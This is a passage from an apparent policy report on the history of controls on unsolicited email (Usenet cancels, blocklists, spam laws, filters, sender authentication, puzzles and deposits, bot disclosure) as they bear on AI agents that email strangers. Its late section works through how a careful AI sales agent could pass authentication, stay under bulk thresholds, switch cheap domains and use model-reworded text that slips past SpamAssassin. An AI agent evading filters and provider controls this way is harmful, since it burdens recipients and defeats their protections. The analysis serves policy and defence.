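Accountability was also a problem. By the late 1990s, a program called Cosmo Roadkill was issuing more cancels than any other canceller. It made mistakes, and Skirvin reports that its operator never answered complaints.

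A system called NoCeM avoided some of these problems. Volunteers published lists of posts they considered junk, and each reader or server could choose whose lists to use. Administrators could threaten an entire provider with the "Usenet Death Penalty", under which volunteers cancelled every post from its customers. Skirvin thought the threat alone was enough to make most providers deal with their spammers, though carrying it out punished innocent customers.

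By 1999 the cancels were creating as much traffic as the spam, according to Hambridge and Lunde, and administrators were switching to filters.

### Shared blocklists

Email has no cancel messages, so administrators shared lists of offenders. An early example, Axel Boldt's "Blacklist of Internet Advertisers", published the offenders' names. In 1997 the programmer Paul Vixie started the Realtime Blackhole List. When another computer tried to deliver a message, a mail server could automatically look up that computer's network address and refuse the mail if the address was on the list.

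Each server's owner chose whether to use the list, so using it was easier to defend than deleting posts on other people's machines. But a listing blocked everyone who shared the address, including innocent people. In 1998 the law professor Lawrence Lessig complained that Hewlett-Packard was rejecting mail from MIT because the people running a blocklist disapproved of how MIT ran its servers. He objected that a few unelected volunteers were making policy for the whole network.

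### Is unwanted email a trespass?

Companies also tried an old legal claim, trespass to chattels, which protects movable property from interference. Before *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), the online service CompuServe had told the bulk emailer Cyber Promotions to stop and had tried to filter its messages, but Cyber Promotions disguised their origin and kept sending them. A federal court in Ohio issued a preliminary injunction against Cyber Promotions. The mail used up storage and processing power, and complaints from subscribers hurt CompuServe's business, although the equipment suffered no physical damage.

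In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's supreme court ruled by four votes to three that a former Intel employee had not trespassed on the company's computers by emailing its staff. Over almost two years, Ken Hamidi had sent six emails criticising Intel's employment practices to as many as 35,000 employees. He removed anyone who asked from his mailing list, but he refused Intel's demand that he stop and got around its attempts to block him. The court held that a trespass claim requires damage to the computer system or interference with its working, and that the six mailings had caused neither. Intel's real complaint was that employees spent time reading and discussing the emails, which the court did not regard as an injury to the computers.

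In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, almost all the harm was lost time, which doesn't support a trespass claim under *Hamidi*. A person in California who receives one unwanted email from an AI agent therefore has no realistic trespass claim, while a mail provider that receives millions might have one. The 1967 postal statute let a householder order a mailer to stop, but trespass law gave Intel no similar right when it demanded that the emails stop.

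### Early rules for programs

Programs that ran unattended had their own rules from the 1990s. Crawlers, which fetch web pages automatically, sometimes overloaded sites by requesting pages too quickly. In 1994 the programmer Martijn Koster proposed that site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and other crawler developers agreed on the format. For example, a site owner can write "User-agent: *" followed by "Disallow: /drafts/" to ask all crawlers to stay out of the drafts folder. A crawler that follows the convention reads the file before it fetches anything else.

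Like a "no soliciting" sign, robots.txt lets a site owner refuse all crawlers in advance. But it has no means of enforcement, and a crawler can give a false name. Later proposals for signed web requests are meant to prevent false names. An owner also can't use robots.txt to say whether a program may email people whose addresses it finds on the site.

Automatic email got its own standard in 2004. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, or RFC 3834, was mainly concerned with programs that answer mail, such as those that send holiday notices. Two of them can reply to each other indefinitely. Moore's main recommendations were:

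- Automatic mail should carry a header, Auto-Submitted, with the value "auto-replied" for a reply or "auto-generated" for a message that a program starts itself.
- A program should not reply to mail whose header shows that it is automatic.
- A program should not send the same absence notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the default.
- When a program provides a service by email, its "From" address should reach the human who maintains it.

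An AI agent's first email to a stranger fits the "auto-generated" category quite well, so agent developers have had a standard, machine-readable way to disclose automation since 2004. However, the label does not identify the operator or distinguish an AI agent from a server's nightly report. The bigger problem is that people selling to strangers have a good reason to leave the header out, since Moore wanted it partly to make filtering easier.

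Wikipedia's volunteer editors went further and required permission. They began developing their bot policy around 2002, when a program called Rambot added roughly 30,000 articles about American towns and counties. Under the later policy, an operator must describe the bot's task and usually complete a trial before volunteers approve it. The bot edits from a separate, labelled account, and its operator must answer complaints. The bot should make about one edit every ten seconds for routine work, or one every five for urgent work. Administrators can block a bot that lacks approval or goes beyond its approved task.

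### When voluntary rules worked

Wikipedia's policy has held up well because administrators can see every edit, undo it and block the account. A bot operator who wants to contribute has nowhere else to do it. The managers of the ARPANET had similar control in 1978. Usenet's administrators could protect their own servers, but a spammer could always find another provider.

Robots.txt lasted a long time without anyone in control. Following it was in the large search companies' interest because they needed websites to cooperate and had reputations to protect. Support weakened when those interests changed. In 2017 the Internet Archive said it had stopped following robots.txt on US government and military sites because the files were making its historical record incomplete. By 2024 publishers were accusing several AI companies of ignoring robots.txt.

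People do not always follow a rule even when it benefits both sides. Preventing endless loops of automatic replies is such a case, yet Bortzmeyer (2007), in *RFC 3834*, complained that people who wrote to a mailing list still got holiday notices from strangers. He blamed programs written by interns who had never read the standard.

The norm against unsolicited advertising failed in email, where senders profited from breaking it, could forge their addresses, and rarely faced anyone with the power to exclude them. An AI agent that sells by email is in much the same position unless its mailbox provider intervenes, and intervention may only delay a determined operator. Internet Direct disabled Canter and Siegel's accounts within days, but by June 1994 they were advertising on Usenet again.

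## Spam laws based on consent and on opt-out, 2002 to 2014

Spam grew from 8% of all email in January 2001 to 65% in July 2004, according to figures from the filtering company Brightmail reported by the Congressional Research Service (2006). The European Union and later Canada required senders to get consent before emailing advertisements, while the United States let anyone send a first advertisement and gave recipients the right to refuse more.

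### The European Union's consent rule

The EU's ePrivacy Directive is a 2002 law on privacy in electronic communications. The original text of its Article 13, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 13 Unsolicited communications*, allows direct marketing by email, fax and "automated calling systems without human intervention" only to subscribers who have consented in advance. The words "without human intervention" apply only to the calling systems, so a salesperson who types a single email advertisement to a stranger needs consent just as a bulk mailer does.

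La Quadrature du Net's *Telecoms Package ePrivacy Original Directives* defines "electronic mail" as any text, voice, sound or image message that the network or the recipient's device can store until the recipient collects it, which includes text messages. In 2009 the EU widened the rule on machines to cover "automated calling and communication systems", as the amended *Article 13 Unsolicited communications* shows.

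A company that obtained a customer's address during a sale may advertise its own similar products if it offers a free and easy way to object. A shop that sold someone running shoes can email them about socks, but it can't pass the address to a travel agency.

The consent rule protects individuals, and each country decides how far to protect companies. Britain, for example, let advertisers email corporate addresses without consent. The directive also bans marketing email that hides the sender's identity or lacks a valid address where recipients can ask for the emails to stop.

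### The American right to refuse

The CAN-SPAM Act took effect on January 1, 2004. In U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 187*, the Act as passed, legislators declared that recipients have a right to decline "additional" commercial email from the same source. The main requirements for a commercial email are:

- The header, which shows where a message came from, must not be materially false or misleading. According to the text on GovInfo, this rule also covers messages about an existing transaction, such as receipts.
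- The subject line must not mislead people about the content.
- The message must say that it is an advertisement, unless the recipient agreed to receive it, and must give a valid postal address.
- The message must offer a way to refuse further mail that works for at least 30 days, and the sender must stop within ten business days of a refusal.

The FTC considered shortening the ten-day deadline in 2005 but kept it when it finished its rules in 2008. It also barred senders from charging people to unsubscribe or making them visit more than one web page to do so.

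A business can't avoid the Act by hiring someone else to send its mail. Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) defines "initiating" a message as originating or transmitting it, or "procuring" its sending, which means intentionally paying or inducing another person to initiate it on one's behalf. Several people can initiate the same message, so if a shop pays a marketing firm to email strangers, both are responsible.

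Companies that only carry mail are exempt because the definition excludes "routine conveyance", which is the automatic technical handling of a message for which another person has identified the recipients. The requirement that another person identify the recipients matters when software picks them.

The FTC, other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the Act, but ordinary recipients can't. The Act also overrode most state laws on commercial email, except for their bans on falsity and deception. California's opt-in law, due to take effect the same day as the Act, would have let recipients claim $1,000 per message.

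### Canada's exception for published addresses

Canada's anti-spam law received assent in December 2010 and came into force on July 1, 2014, according to Blaney McMurtry's *Canada's Anti-Spam Law Comes into Force on July 1, 2014* (2014). The law requires consent for commercial emails and texts, with penalties of up to C$10 million for a company. An email that asks for consent is itself a commercial message, so a company can't email strangers to ask for their consent. The law applies to anyone who sends a message or causes or permits it to be sent.

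Consent can be express or implied. It is implied if the recipient bought something from the sender in the past two years, made an enquiry in the past six months, or recently donated to the charity sending the message. In its handout *Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL)* (2021), the CRTC, the national communications regulator, warns senders to keep records because they have to prove either kind of consent.

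Under the text from Justice Canada, publishing an address also implies consent if three conditions are met. The person must have published the address conspicuously or had someone else do so. The address must not appear beside a statement refusing unsolicited commercial messages. The message must be relevant to the person's work or official role. For example, an accountant who lists her address on her firm's website without such a statement has given implied consent to an advertisement for tax software, but not to one for holiday cruises.

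The CRTC reads these conditions strictly. Blackstone Learning, a training company, advertised courses to government employees and argued that their addresses were all online. The regulator ruled in 2016 that the exception requires more than "simple public availability", as Mondaq's *Dear CASL when can I rely on implied consent* explains. The company had offered little evidence of where it found the addresses or why its courses were relevant to each recipient.

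The three laws treat the same message quite differently:

| | European Union | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| First advertisement to a stranger | Individuals must consent; countries decide about companies | Allowed | Needs express or implied consent |
| Stranger who publishes a work address | No special exception | Allowed | Allowed if relevant to their work and they have posted no refusal |
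| Existing customer | Similar products only, with an opt-out | Allowed until they refuse | Allowed for two years after a purchase, unless they refuse |
| Deadline for stopping | None in the directive | Ten business days | Ten business days |
| Can a recipient sue? | Yes, since the 2009 amendment | No | No; the government suspended a planned right in 2017 |

### Why the FTC advised against a do-not-email registry

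Congress also told the FTC to plan an email version of the do-not-call registry and to report any concerns. In June 2004 the commissioners voted 5–0 to issue a report advising against an email registry, according to the FTC's announcement (2004).

Their main worry was that spammers would use the registry to find working addresses. In FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), the problem works like this:

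1. A spammer submits a list of a million addresses, many of them dead, for checking.
2. The registry returns the list without the addresses of people who have registered.
3. The spammer compares the two lists. The missing addresses all belong to people who answered a confirmation email when they registered, so they very probably work.
4. The spammer writes to those people, or sells their addresses.

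Several companies proposed storing the addresses as hashes, scrambled strings that nobody can practically turn back into addresses. But the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten pointed out that anyone who already had an address could still check whether it was on the list. The list has to allow this check so that honest marketers know whom to leave out, which means dishonest marketers can use it too.

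The FTC expected about 300 million registrations, which would be worth $3 million even at a cent each. The National Consumers League thought spammers would have little reason to target people who had just said they didn't want advertisements. That is reasonable for spammers who need buyers, but some earned money for each message delivered or by selling addresses.

Two other designs would have kept individual addresses secret. One would have let a whole domain, such as a company or an internet provider, register its objection to spam. But providers already banned unsolicited bulk mail, and spammers ignored the bans. The other would have had marketers send all their messages through an approved forwarding service, which would drop those addressed to registered people. The FTC feared that a failure at this service could stop email across the country. Felten thought engineers could avoid that,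 but he expected outlaw spammers to bypass the service.

The FTC also doubted that it could catch violators. Phone companies record who places a call so that they can bill for it, but email had no equivalent. One internet provider analysed 45 million spam messages from 2003 and could link only 2.6 million to anyone. After about 12,100 hours of work, it had identified 271 parties and had enough evidence to sue or warn 91 of them. The FTC therefore wanted a way to authenticate senders before it would consider a registry.

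These objections are weaker in some cases. A registry would reveal little about people who already publish a working address on their websites. It would also be easier to enforce against companies that send under their real names, though those companies were never the main source of spam.

### Why Virginia's law failed

Unlike CAN-SPAM's ban on false headers, Virginia's covered unsolicited bulk email of any kind, and it failed in the Jaynes case for that reason.

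The state's supreme court had at first upheld Jaynes's conviction in February 2008, ruling that he could not challenge the law on behalf of other speakers. It then agreed to rehear that question and reversed itself in September, according to the ACLU of Virginia's *Commonwealth v. Jaynes (amicus)*. In 2009, the US Supreme Court declined to take the case.

Virginia had argued that its law merely prohibited a kind of trespass, so the First Amendment did not apply. The court rejected this argument and applied strict scrutiny, as JURIST's *Virginia high court finds anti-spam law unconstitutional* (2008) reports. Under that test, a state needs a compelling reason for restricting speech and must restrict no more than necessary. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the judges observed that the law would have prohibited emailing the Federalist Papers, the political essays of the 1780s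 signed "Publius".

The court's view that anonymous senders have to falsify routing information is debatable. A sender could open a webmail account under a pseudonym and leave the headers accurate. This offers weaker anonymity, though, because a court could order the webmail company to hand over what it knew about the account.

Virginia narrowed its law to commercial email in 2010. The ruling left open whether a state could require senders of political or personal email to stop when a recipient asks. Such a rule would probably be easier to defend than a ban on anonymity, since the US Supreme Court had already ruled in *Rowan* that householders could stop all further post from a particular mailer.

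### What the spam laws achieved

Most spammers ignored CAN-SPAM. The filtering company MX Logic checked 10,000 spam messages a week during 2004 and found that 97% broke the law, according to Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005). Compliance reached 7% that December, but in 2006 it never reached 1%, as InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reports.

Most established retailers, by contrast, honoured requests to unsubscribe. In 2005, FTC staff used three new email accounts to sign up for offers from 100 leading online shops, waited six weeks and then unsubscribed. 89% of the shops honoured all three requests and 93% honoured at least one. In a later audit of the top 200 online retailers, the Online Trust Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 10% violated American and Canadian law.

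According to Magill (2005), an FTC official contrasted the 89% with a pre-Act finding that 66% of opt-out links in commercial email didn't work. This comparison is weak evidence of the Act's effect, because the later test covered only well-known retailers, whose links may have worked all along. The staff had also asked for the mail, so the test did not measure how companies treat strangers.

The most careful before-and-after study of the law is *CAN SPAM Act* (2009), by the criminologist Alex Kigerl. He used 2,071,965 spam messages, received between 1998 and 2008 by accounts set up only to attract spam, to test whether the monthly numbers shifted when the law took effect. He found no significant change in the amount of spam, or in the share of messages that offered an opt-out or gave a postal address.

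However, this was a weak test of the effect on volume. Kigerl estimated that volume fell by about 12%, but the 95% margin of error runs from a fall of about 55% to a rise of about 70%. He also modeled the effect as a sudden shift in January 2004, so he could easily have missed a gradual one.

Kigerl found that the share of accurate subject lines fell by about 9 percentage points. His program counted a subject line as accurate if it shared an uncommon word with the message, and its ratings matched a human checker's poorly. The decline also seems to have begun in 2002, before the Act, so there is little reason to think the Act caused it.

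Enforcement was sparse. By December 2005 the FTC had brought 20 cases, and the Department of Justice, states and internet providers had brought more than 30 others, according to the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). That is about 25 cases a year, while a single provider had identified 271 parties sending spam.

A later study of 5.5 million messages, *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015), compared spam with news reports of enforcement. Months with more trials and convictions tended to precede months with less spam, but fines made no apparent difference. Spam was also lower when detentions totaled more days, but higher when there were more news stories about detentions. Kigerl suggests that short detentions emboldened spammers. Several measures gave conflicting results, so some of these patterns could be due to chance,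 and his case for longer prison sentences needs stronger evidence.

Europe's consent rule did not obviously reduce spam either. Spam rose from 37% of British email in June 2003 to 54.9% in December, when Britain adopted the rule, and to 60.1% the following April. The FTC cited these figures as evidence that opt-in had failed. But four months is a short trial, and nobody knows how much spam Britain would have had without the rule. CAN-SPAM also failed by that standard, since spam rose from 60% to 80% of global email in the Act's first year, according to one security company's figures, which Kigerl cites.

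The results for Canada look better. Cloudmark, an email security company, reported in 2015 that spam sent from Canada had fallen by about 37% after the law took effect, and that Canadians were receiving about 29% less email. The 29% figure included legitimate mail, so some of the missing email may have been newsletters that people wanted. Cloudmark's comparison also had no control group.

### What spam totals can't show

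Suppose people in a country receive 1,000 unsolicited advertisements a month, 50 of them from businesses that obey the law. The country adopts an opt-in rule, and those businesses stop. Meanwhile, the senders who ignore the law send 20% more, so the total rises to 1,140. The share sent by law-abiding businesses falls from 5% to zero. A researcher would see more spam and worse compliance, even though the rule had stopped every sender who was willing to obey it.

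Studies of total spam therefore can't show whether opt-in or opt-out works better on law-abiding companies. They mostly show that neither rule has much effect on senders whom the authorities can't find. The retailer audits are more relevant to companies that use their own names, and they suggest that most of these companies will follow a clear rule even when enforcement is rare.

### The arguments for opt-in and opt-out

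Supporters of opt-in point out that recipients can't opt out fast enough to keep up. If 100,000 businesses each sent someone a single lawful advertisement a year, that person would get 274 a day, and unsubscribing from one sender would not stop the others. EPIC (2005), an American privacy group, also complained about the number of companies using email marketing. It suggested letting people remove themselves from the databases of list brokers, since about 100 companies handled most of the trade in addresses.

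Defenders of opt-out can point out that American businesses have been free to do this since 2004 and mostly haven't. Businesses held back because choosing recipients and writing to them took work, and because filters and angry customers could hurt them. The Act itself doesn't limit first messages, so the defenders' argument depends entirely on those other restraints.

Opt-in also puts the burden of proof on the sender, and people who want to be left alone don't have to answer an unknown sender. The anti-spam lawyer Dan Balsam told Krebs on Security (2017) that it was "ridiculous" for American law to allow spam until the recipient objects. Kigerl thinks an opt-in rule would be simpler to enforce and would at least reduce the annoyance from legitimate marketers. The rule still wouldn't help investigators find senders who hide.

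The strongest argument for opt-out is that a new business has no customers who could have consented, so a strict opt-in rule favours companies that already have mailing lists. Senders who break the law ignore both rules, so the stricter one burdens only honest senders. Supporters of opt-in answer that newcomers can buy advertisements or meet people in person, though these usually cost more than an email.

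Canada's exception for published addresses deals with much of this problem. A newcomer may write to people whose work makes the offer relevant, and people who don't want such offers can say so beside their address. But relevance is a matter of judgement, and a sender can plausibly argue that almost any product suits almost any job.

American opponents of opt-in also raise the First Amendment, but the objection is weaker for advertisements than it was for the anonymous political mail in *Jaynes*. Federal appeals courts upheld the 1991 ban on unsolicited fax advertisements in 1995 and 2003, partly because the faxes used recipients' paper and tied up their machines. An email mainly takes up its recipient's time, so Congress would need to rely more heavily on privacy to defend a similar rule for email.

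## Filters, sender authentication and prices, 2002 to 2024

Most email was still spam years after these laws took effect, but people saw much less of it because mailbox providers such as Gmail and Yahoo filtered it out. Their software checks the text of a message and the record of its sender. Some researchers wanted to charge senders instead, but their schemes were never widely adopted.

### Scoring the words

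Early filters relied on handwritten rules, such as blocking any message that contained "Viagra", and spammers got around them by writing "V1agra". The programmer Paul Graham's 2002 essay "A Plan for Spam" popularised a statistical filter. It counts how often each word appears in a user's spam and in the mail they want, then uses the counts to score new messages. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail.

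Suppose "refinance" appears in 4% of a user's spam and 0.1% of their wanted mail, which makes it 40 times as common in spam. "Thursday" appears in 1% of the spam and 10% of the wanted mail, so it is a tenth as common in spam. If the user gets equal amounts of spam and wanted mail, the odds that a message containing both words is spam are 40 × 0.1, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% probability. A cautious filter would still deliver the message, because losing a real email is worse than seeing an advertisement.

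According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), spammers responded to content filters by making every message slightly different and sending more of them. They responded to blocklists by sending through botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose addresses were not yet on any list.

### Following one message through the checks

Email originally let senders put any address they liked in the "From" line. Engineers have since produced three standards for the kind of authentication that the FTC found lacking in 2004. Suppose a translation firm's AI agent writes from anna@lingua.example to a Gmail user:

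1. Gmail's server looks at the network address of the computer delivering the message. It may refuse the mail if that address has a bad record or no matching domain name.
2. The server checks SPF (Sender Policy Framework). The firm has published a list of network addresses that may send mail for its domain, and the server confirms that this one is on it. SPF checks a return address that the recipient doesn't normally see, which can differ from the one in the "From" line.
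3. The server checks DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The firm's mail system has signed the message, much as phone companies sign calls under STIR/SHAKEN, and the server checks the signature.
4. The server checks DMARC, which connects these results to the "From" line. The domain that passed SPF or DKIM must match the domain that the recipient sees. If neither does, the firm's published policy asks the server to take no action, treat the message as suspicious or reject it.
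5. The server weighs the sender's reputation and the content, then chooses the inbox or the spam folder.
6. If the recipient marks the message as spam, later mail from lingua.example becomes more likely to go to the spam folder.

A DMARC pass means only that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name. Herr and Levine (2026) warn in the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, that a pass doesn't make a message safe or desirable. A spammer can register a new domain and pass all three checks. DMARC also doesn't check for lookalike domains or misleading display names, such as a bank's name in front of an unrelated address.

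The checks authenticate domains, so they can't show whether Anna is a person or an AI agent, or who gave the agent its goal. They make it harder for a sender to escape a bad reputation or exploit someone else's good one, because a provider can hold a domain responsible for mail that passes and ignore forgeries when it judges the domain. Yahoo's *FAQs* list the reputations of a message's network address, domain and links among the factors Yahoo considers.

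### What spam earned and what it cost

Kanich and colleagues measured how often spam led to a sale by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders to Storm's hijacked computers and changed the links in some of the spam to point to a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy returned an error when a visitor tried to check out, so the researchers counted attempted purchases. They argued that this was ethical because Storm would have sent the same messages anyway and their site was harmless.

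| Stage | Pharmacy messages or people |
|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted | about 82.7 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. But about one visitor in 376 tried to buy something, so the spammers' main difficulty was getting people to see the message and click. Filters caused much of that difficulty. Only about 1 in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to the researchers' test accounts at Gmail reached the inbox, and none did at Hotmail. These figures come from one campaign over a few weeks, and a better-disguised one might have had more success.

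Spammers for hire charged up to $80 per million messages, so a campaign of this size could have cost about $27,800. The attempted purchases averaged around $100 and totaled roughly $2,800. The campaign would therefore have made sense only for someone who could send the messages much more cheaply, such as the botnet's owners. At Storm's rate of sales, an AI agent that spent 2 cents on each message would spend about $248,000 per sale, so it would need to choose its recipients far better than Storm did.

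*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society lost about $100 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $20 for every dollar of profit in the earlier example of 10,000 messages. The true ratio was probably higher, since the estimate leaves out costs in other countries and uses revenue rather than profit. Rao and Reiley thought the costs would have been much greater if companies had not invested in anti-spam technology.

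### Making the sender solve a puzzle

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to do some computation for every email. The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and a number, then runs the result through a hash function, which turns it into an unpredictable string of bits. It repeats this with different numbers until the string begins with enough zeros. The recipient can check the answer with a single calculation.

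If the string must begin with 20 zeros, a solution takes about a million tries on average. On a computer that makes a million tries a second, someone who sends 100 emails a day would use less than two minutes of computing time. A spammer sending 10 million would need about 116 days.

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), the security researchers Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to run and that a spammer earned 0.005 cents per message. At those rates, a spammer would need to send 20,000 messages a day to break even, so a puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would remove the profit. But advertisers of very profitable goods could afford to pay 0.1 cents per message, as some had in the past, and stopping their spam would take a puzzle of about 43 seconds.

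Hijacked computers made the problem worse, because their owners, not the spammers, would pay for the electricity. The best commercial filters already kept spam down to about 6% of the volume of legitimate mail. Cutting that to 1% would require puzzles that took 346 seconds each if spammers controlled a million machines. Laurie and Clayton checked the resulting limit of about 11 emails an hour against the records of some 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that it would have inconvenienced 13% of legitimate users.

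Back objected that this ignored a version of the scheme that required proof of work only for introductions, so regular correspondents could write freely. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this version might change the calculations but would add many complications. It would at least place the burden on messages to strangers.

Hashcash also had trouble getting started, because recipients couldn't require a puzzle that most senders didn't solve, and senders had little reason to solve one that nobody required. Adam Back was aware of this and used solved puzzles only as evidence that a message was legitimate, so that filters would block fewer real emails.

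A puzzle would do little to discourage an AI agent. On a computer that costs $1 a day, 346 seconds of work adds about 0.4 cents to a message that already costs 2 cents. In the earlier example, each recipient lost about 21 cents' worth of time. The puzzle would have to take the computer five hours to cost the sender that much.

### Deposits that the recipient can keep

Charging money would avoid the problem of fast or stolen computers, unless thieves could also spend their victims' money. But a flat fee would apply to legitimate senders as well as spammers. In slides for a 2004 talk, Laurie and Clayton estimated that one cent per email would come to $91 billion a year.

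In 2004, Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a more selective charge called an attention bond. A stranger who wants to write to someone puts down a deposit. The recipient reads the message, then either keeps the money or lets the sender have it back. People already in the recipient's contacts pay nothing.

Suppose the deposit in the earlier campaign is 21 cents. If every recipient except the two buyers keeps it, the operator loses about $2,100, turning a $100 profit into a $2,000 loss. Someone with a good question about a philosopher's paper risks only 21 cents and will probably get it back. The deposit compensates recipients for their time, whereas Hashcash only uses up electricity. In some cases a deposit could even work better than a perfect spam filter, because recipients can learn something about a message from the sender's willingness to risk money on it.

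Attention bonds needed a payment system that could move a few cents between any two email users, and none existed in 2004. Like Hashcash, they were also hard to adopt, since anyone who demanded a deposit would lose mail from everyone who had not joined. Recipients might keep the money even when they liked the message, or try to attract mail to collect deposits. A charge of 21 cents is trivial to a company, but a charge on writing to strangers falls hardest on the people with "poorly financed causes" whom Justice Black wanted to protect in *Struthers*.

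The closest widely used system is probably LinkedIn's InMail, which charges members a credit to message a stranger and returns it if the stranger replies within 90 days. LinkedIn can do this because it controls both the sender's and recipient's accounts.

### The bulk-sender rules of 2024

No single company controls email, but Gmail and Yahoo have so many users that most businesses need both to accept their mail. In February 2024 both began enforcing similar rules for bulk senders, set out in Google's *Email sender guidelines* and Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations*.

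| | Gmail | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a bulk sender? | Anyone who sends about 5,000 messages in 24 hours to personal accounts | Anyone who sends a "significant volume"; Yahoo gives no figure |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Spam complaints | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% or more | Below 0.3% |
| Unsubscribing from marketing mail | One click, through a web request | One click; an automatic email to the sender is also acceptable |
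| Time to act on a request | 48 hours | Two days |

Gmail counts all messages from the same main domain together, so a company can't stay under the threshold by spreading its mail across subdomains. Once a domain reaches the threshold, Gmail permanently classifies it as a bulk sender. At 5,000 messages a day, 15 complaints reach the 0.3% ceiling.

*Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017), also known as RFC 8058, sets the standard for one-click unsubscribing. Mail programs could already show an unsubscribe button that used a link in the message's header. But CSA's *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017) explains that security software often opens every link to check it for malicious content, which could unsubscribe people by accident. Asking people to confirm on a web page would have prevented this, but the button would no longer have unsubscribed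 them in one click. Under RFC 8058, the button sends a web request containing the words "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click", and opening the link does not unsubscribe anyone.

The two-day limit is much shorter than the ten business days CAN-SPAM allows. However, clicking to unsubscribe removes the person only from the mailing list that the message belonged to.

In 2024, Google reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. The drop is good evidence that senders complied, but it doesn't measure how much unwanted mail people received. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook in May 2025. Gmail tightened enforcement that November, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, and now delays or rejects mail that fails the technical requirements. It doesn't automatically reject marketing mail that lacks a one-click unsubscribe option, but the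 sender of such mail can't get Google's help with delivery problems. Yahoo's unsubscribe rules were still in force in July 2026, when the email company Palisade checked them.

Companies that send mail for others are adding limits too. From December 14, 2026, Zoho's marketing service will cap domains without authentication at 5,000 emails a day, as Touil (2026) reports in *Zoho Caps Unauthenticated Sender Domains at 5,000 Emails a Day*.

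### Would these defences stop a careful AI agent?

Suppose an agent takes 30 days to send the 10,000 individually written messages from the earlier example, using a domain with SPF, DKIM and DMARC set up correctly.

The agent's messages will pass all the authentication checks. It sends about 333 a day, so even if every recipient used Gmail, it would be far below the bulk threshold and would not have to offer one-click unsubscribing. Gmail's sender rules also don't cover mail to organisations that use Google Workspace, the business version of Google's services, so they don't apply to many messages sent to work addresses. GMass, a company that sells software for emailing strangers, expected the 2024 rules to have little effect on its kind of customer.

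The complaint ceiling applies to small senders too, but is harder to enforce against them. If an agent sends 40 messages in a day and one person reports it, its complaint rate is 2.5%, more than eight times the ceiling. A provider that blocked senders on that basis would also block people who had written 40 ordinary emails and annoyed one recipient. The provider would need to collect complaints over weeks, and by then the operator might have moved to another domain, which costs about $10. Enforcement is easier if many agents share a domain, as a platform such as iLands could arrange, because their messages and complaints are then counted together.

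Filters that look for familiar wording are also weaker against AI. In 2024 the German computer scientists Malte Josten and Torben Weis had a language model reword spam and tested it on SpamAssassin, a popular free filter that uses statistics like Graham's. SpamAssassin mistook up to 73.7% of the reworded messages for legitimate mail. When they only replaced words with dictionary synonyms, at most 0.4% got through. Their results apply less to Gmail, which also weighs the sender's reputation.

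Providers do catch a lot of AI-written mail. A 2025 study by Columbia University researchers and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI had written about half of the spam that Barracuda detected that April. But the sample included only spam that Barracuda had caught, so it can't show how much AI-written spam reached inboxes. Sloan reported a sharp increase in customised AI promotions in May 2026, along with AI-written invitations for authors to submit their books to nonexistent book clubs.

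Reputation is still an obstacle for an agent that sets up its own mail server, as Schneier's correspondent said it had. Google advises new senders to start with a low volume and increase it slowly, which is difficult for an agent with 24 hours to make money. An agent that uses its operator's existing account, as those behind Sloan's promotional emails apparently did, avoids this because providers already trust the account.

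A provider could use its own language model to recognise a sales pitch however the agent worded it. But Danjou was glad to get the pitch he received, which was also unsolicited. To decide whether to hide such a message, the filter would have to predict whether the recipient would want it, and Google's guidelines don't give senders a way to find that out before writing. Google advises against emailing anyone who hasn't signed up, which is stricter than American law.

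## Disclosure rules for bots that pass as people, 2015 to 2024

Email authentication can show which domain sent a message, but not whether a person or a machine wrote it. From 2015 onward, researchers and legislators considered requiring bots to disclose that they are bots.

### Turing's red flag

In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, proposed a law to stop machines from passing as people outside the laboratory. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to test a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass as a person in conversation. Walsh took the "red flag" from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with one. He conceded that the Act restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it, but he thought the public had a right to a warning until it had adjusted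 to a new technology.

Walsh proposed that designers should make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and that a system "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". The other agent could also be a program, so a bot sent to buy a car would know whether it was negotiating with a person. Walsh applied the idea to driverless cars, poker bots and Apple's assistant Siri. When he asked Siri if it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status.

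Walsh was less sure about written text. He preferred to know whether a person had written what he was reading, but accepted that a table of stock prices might not need a label. An email from an AI agent is a clearer case for a label, because it starts an interaction and usually invites a reply.

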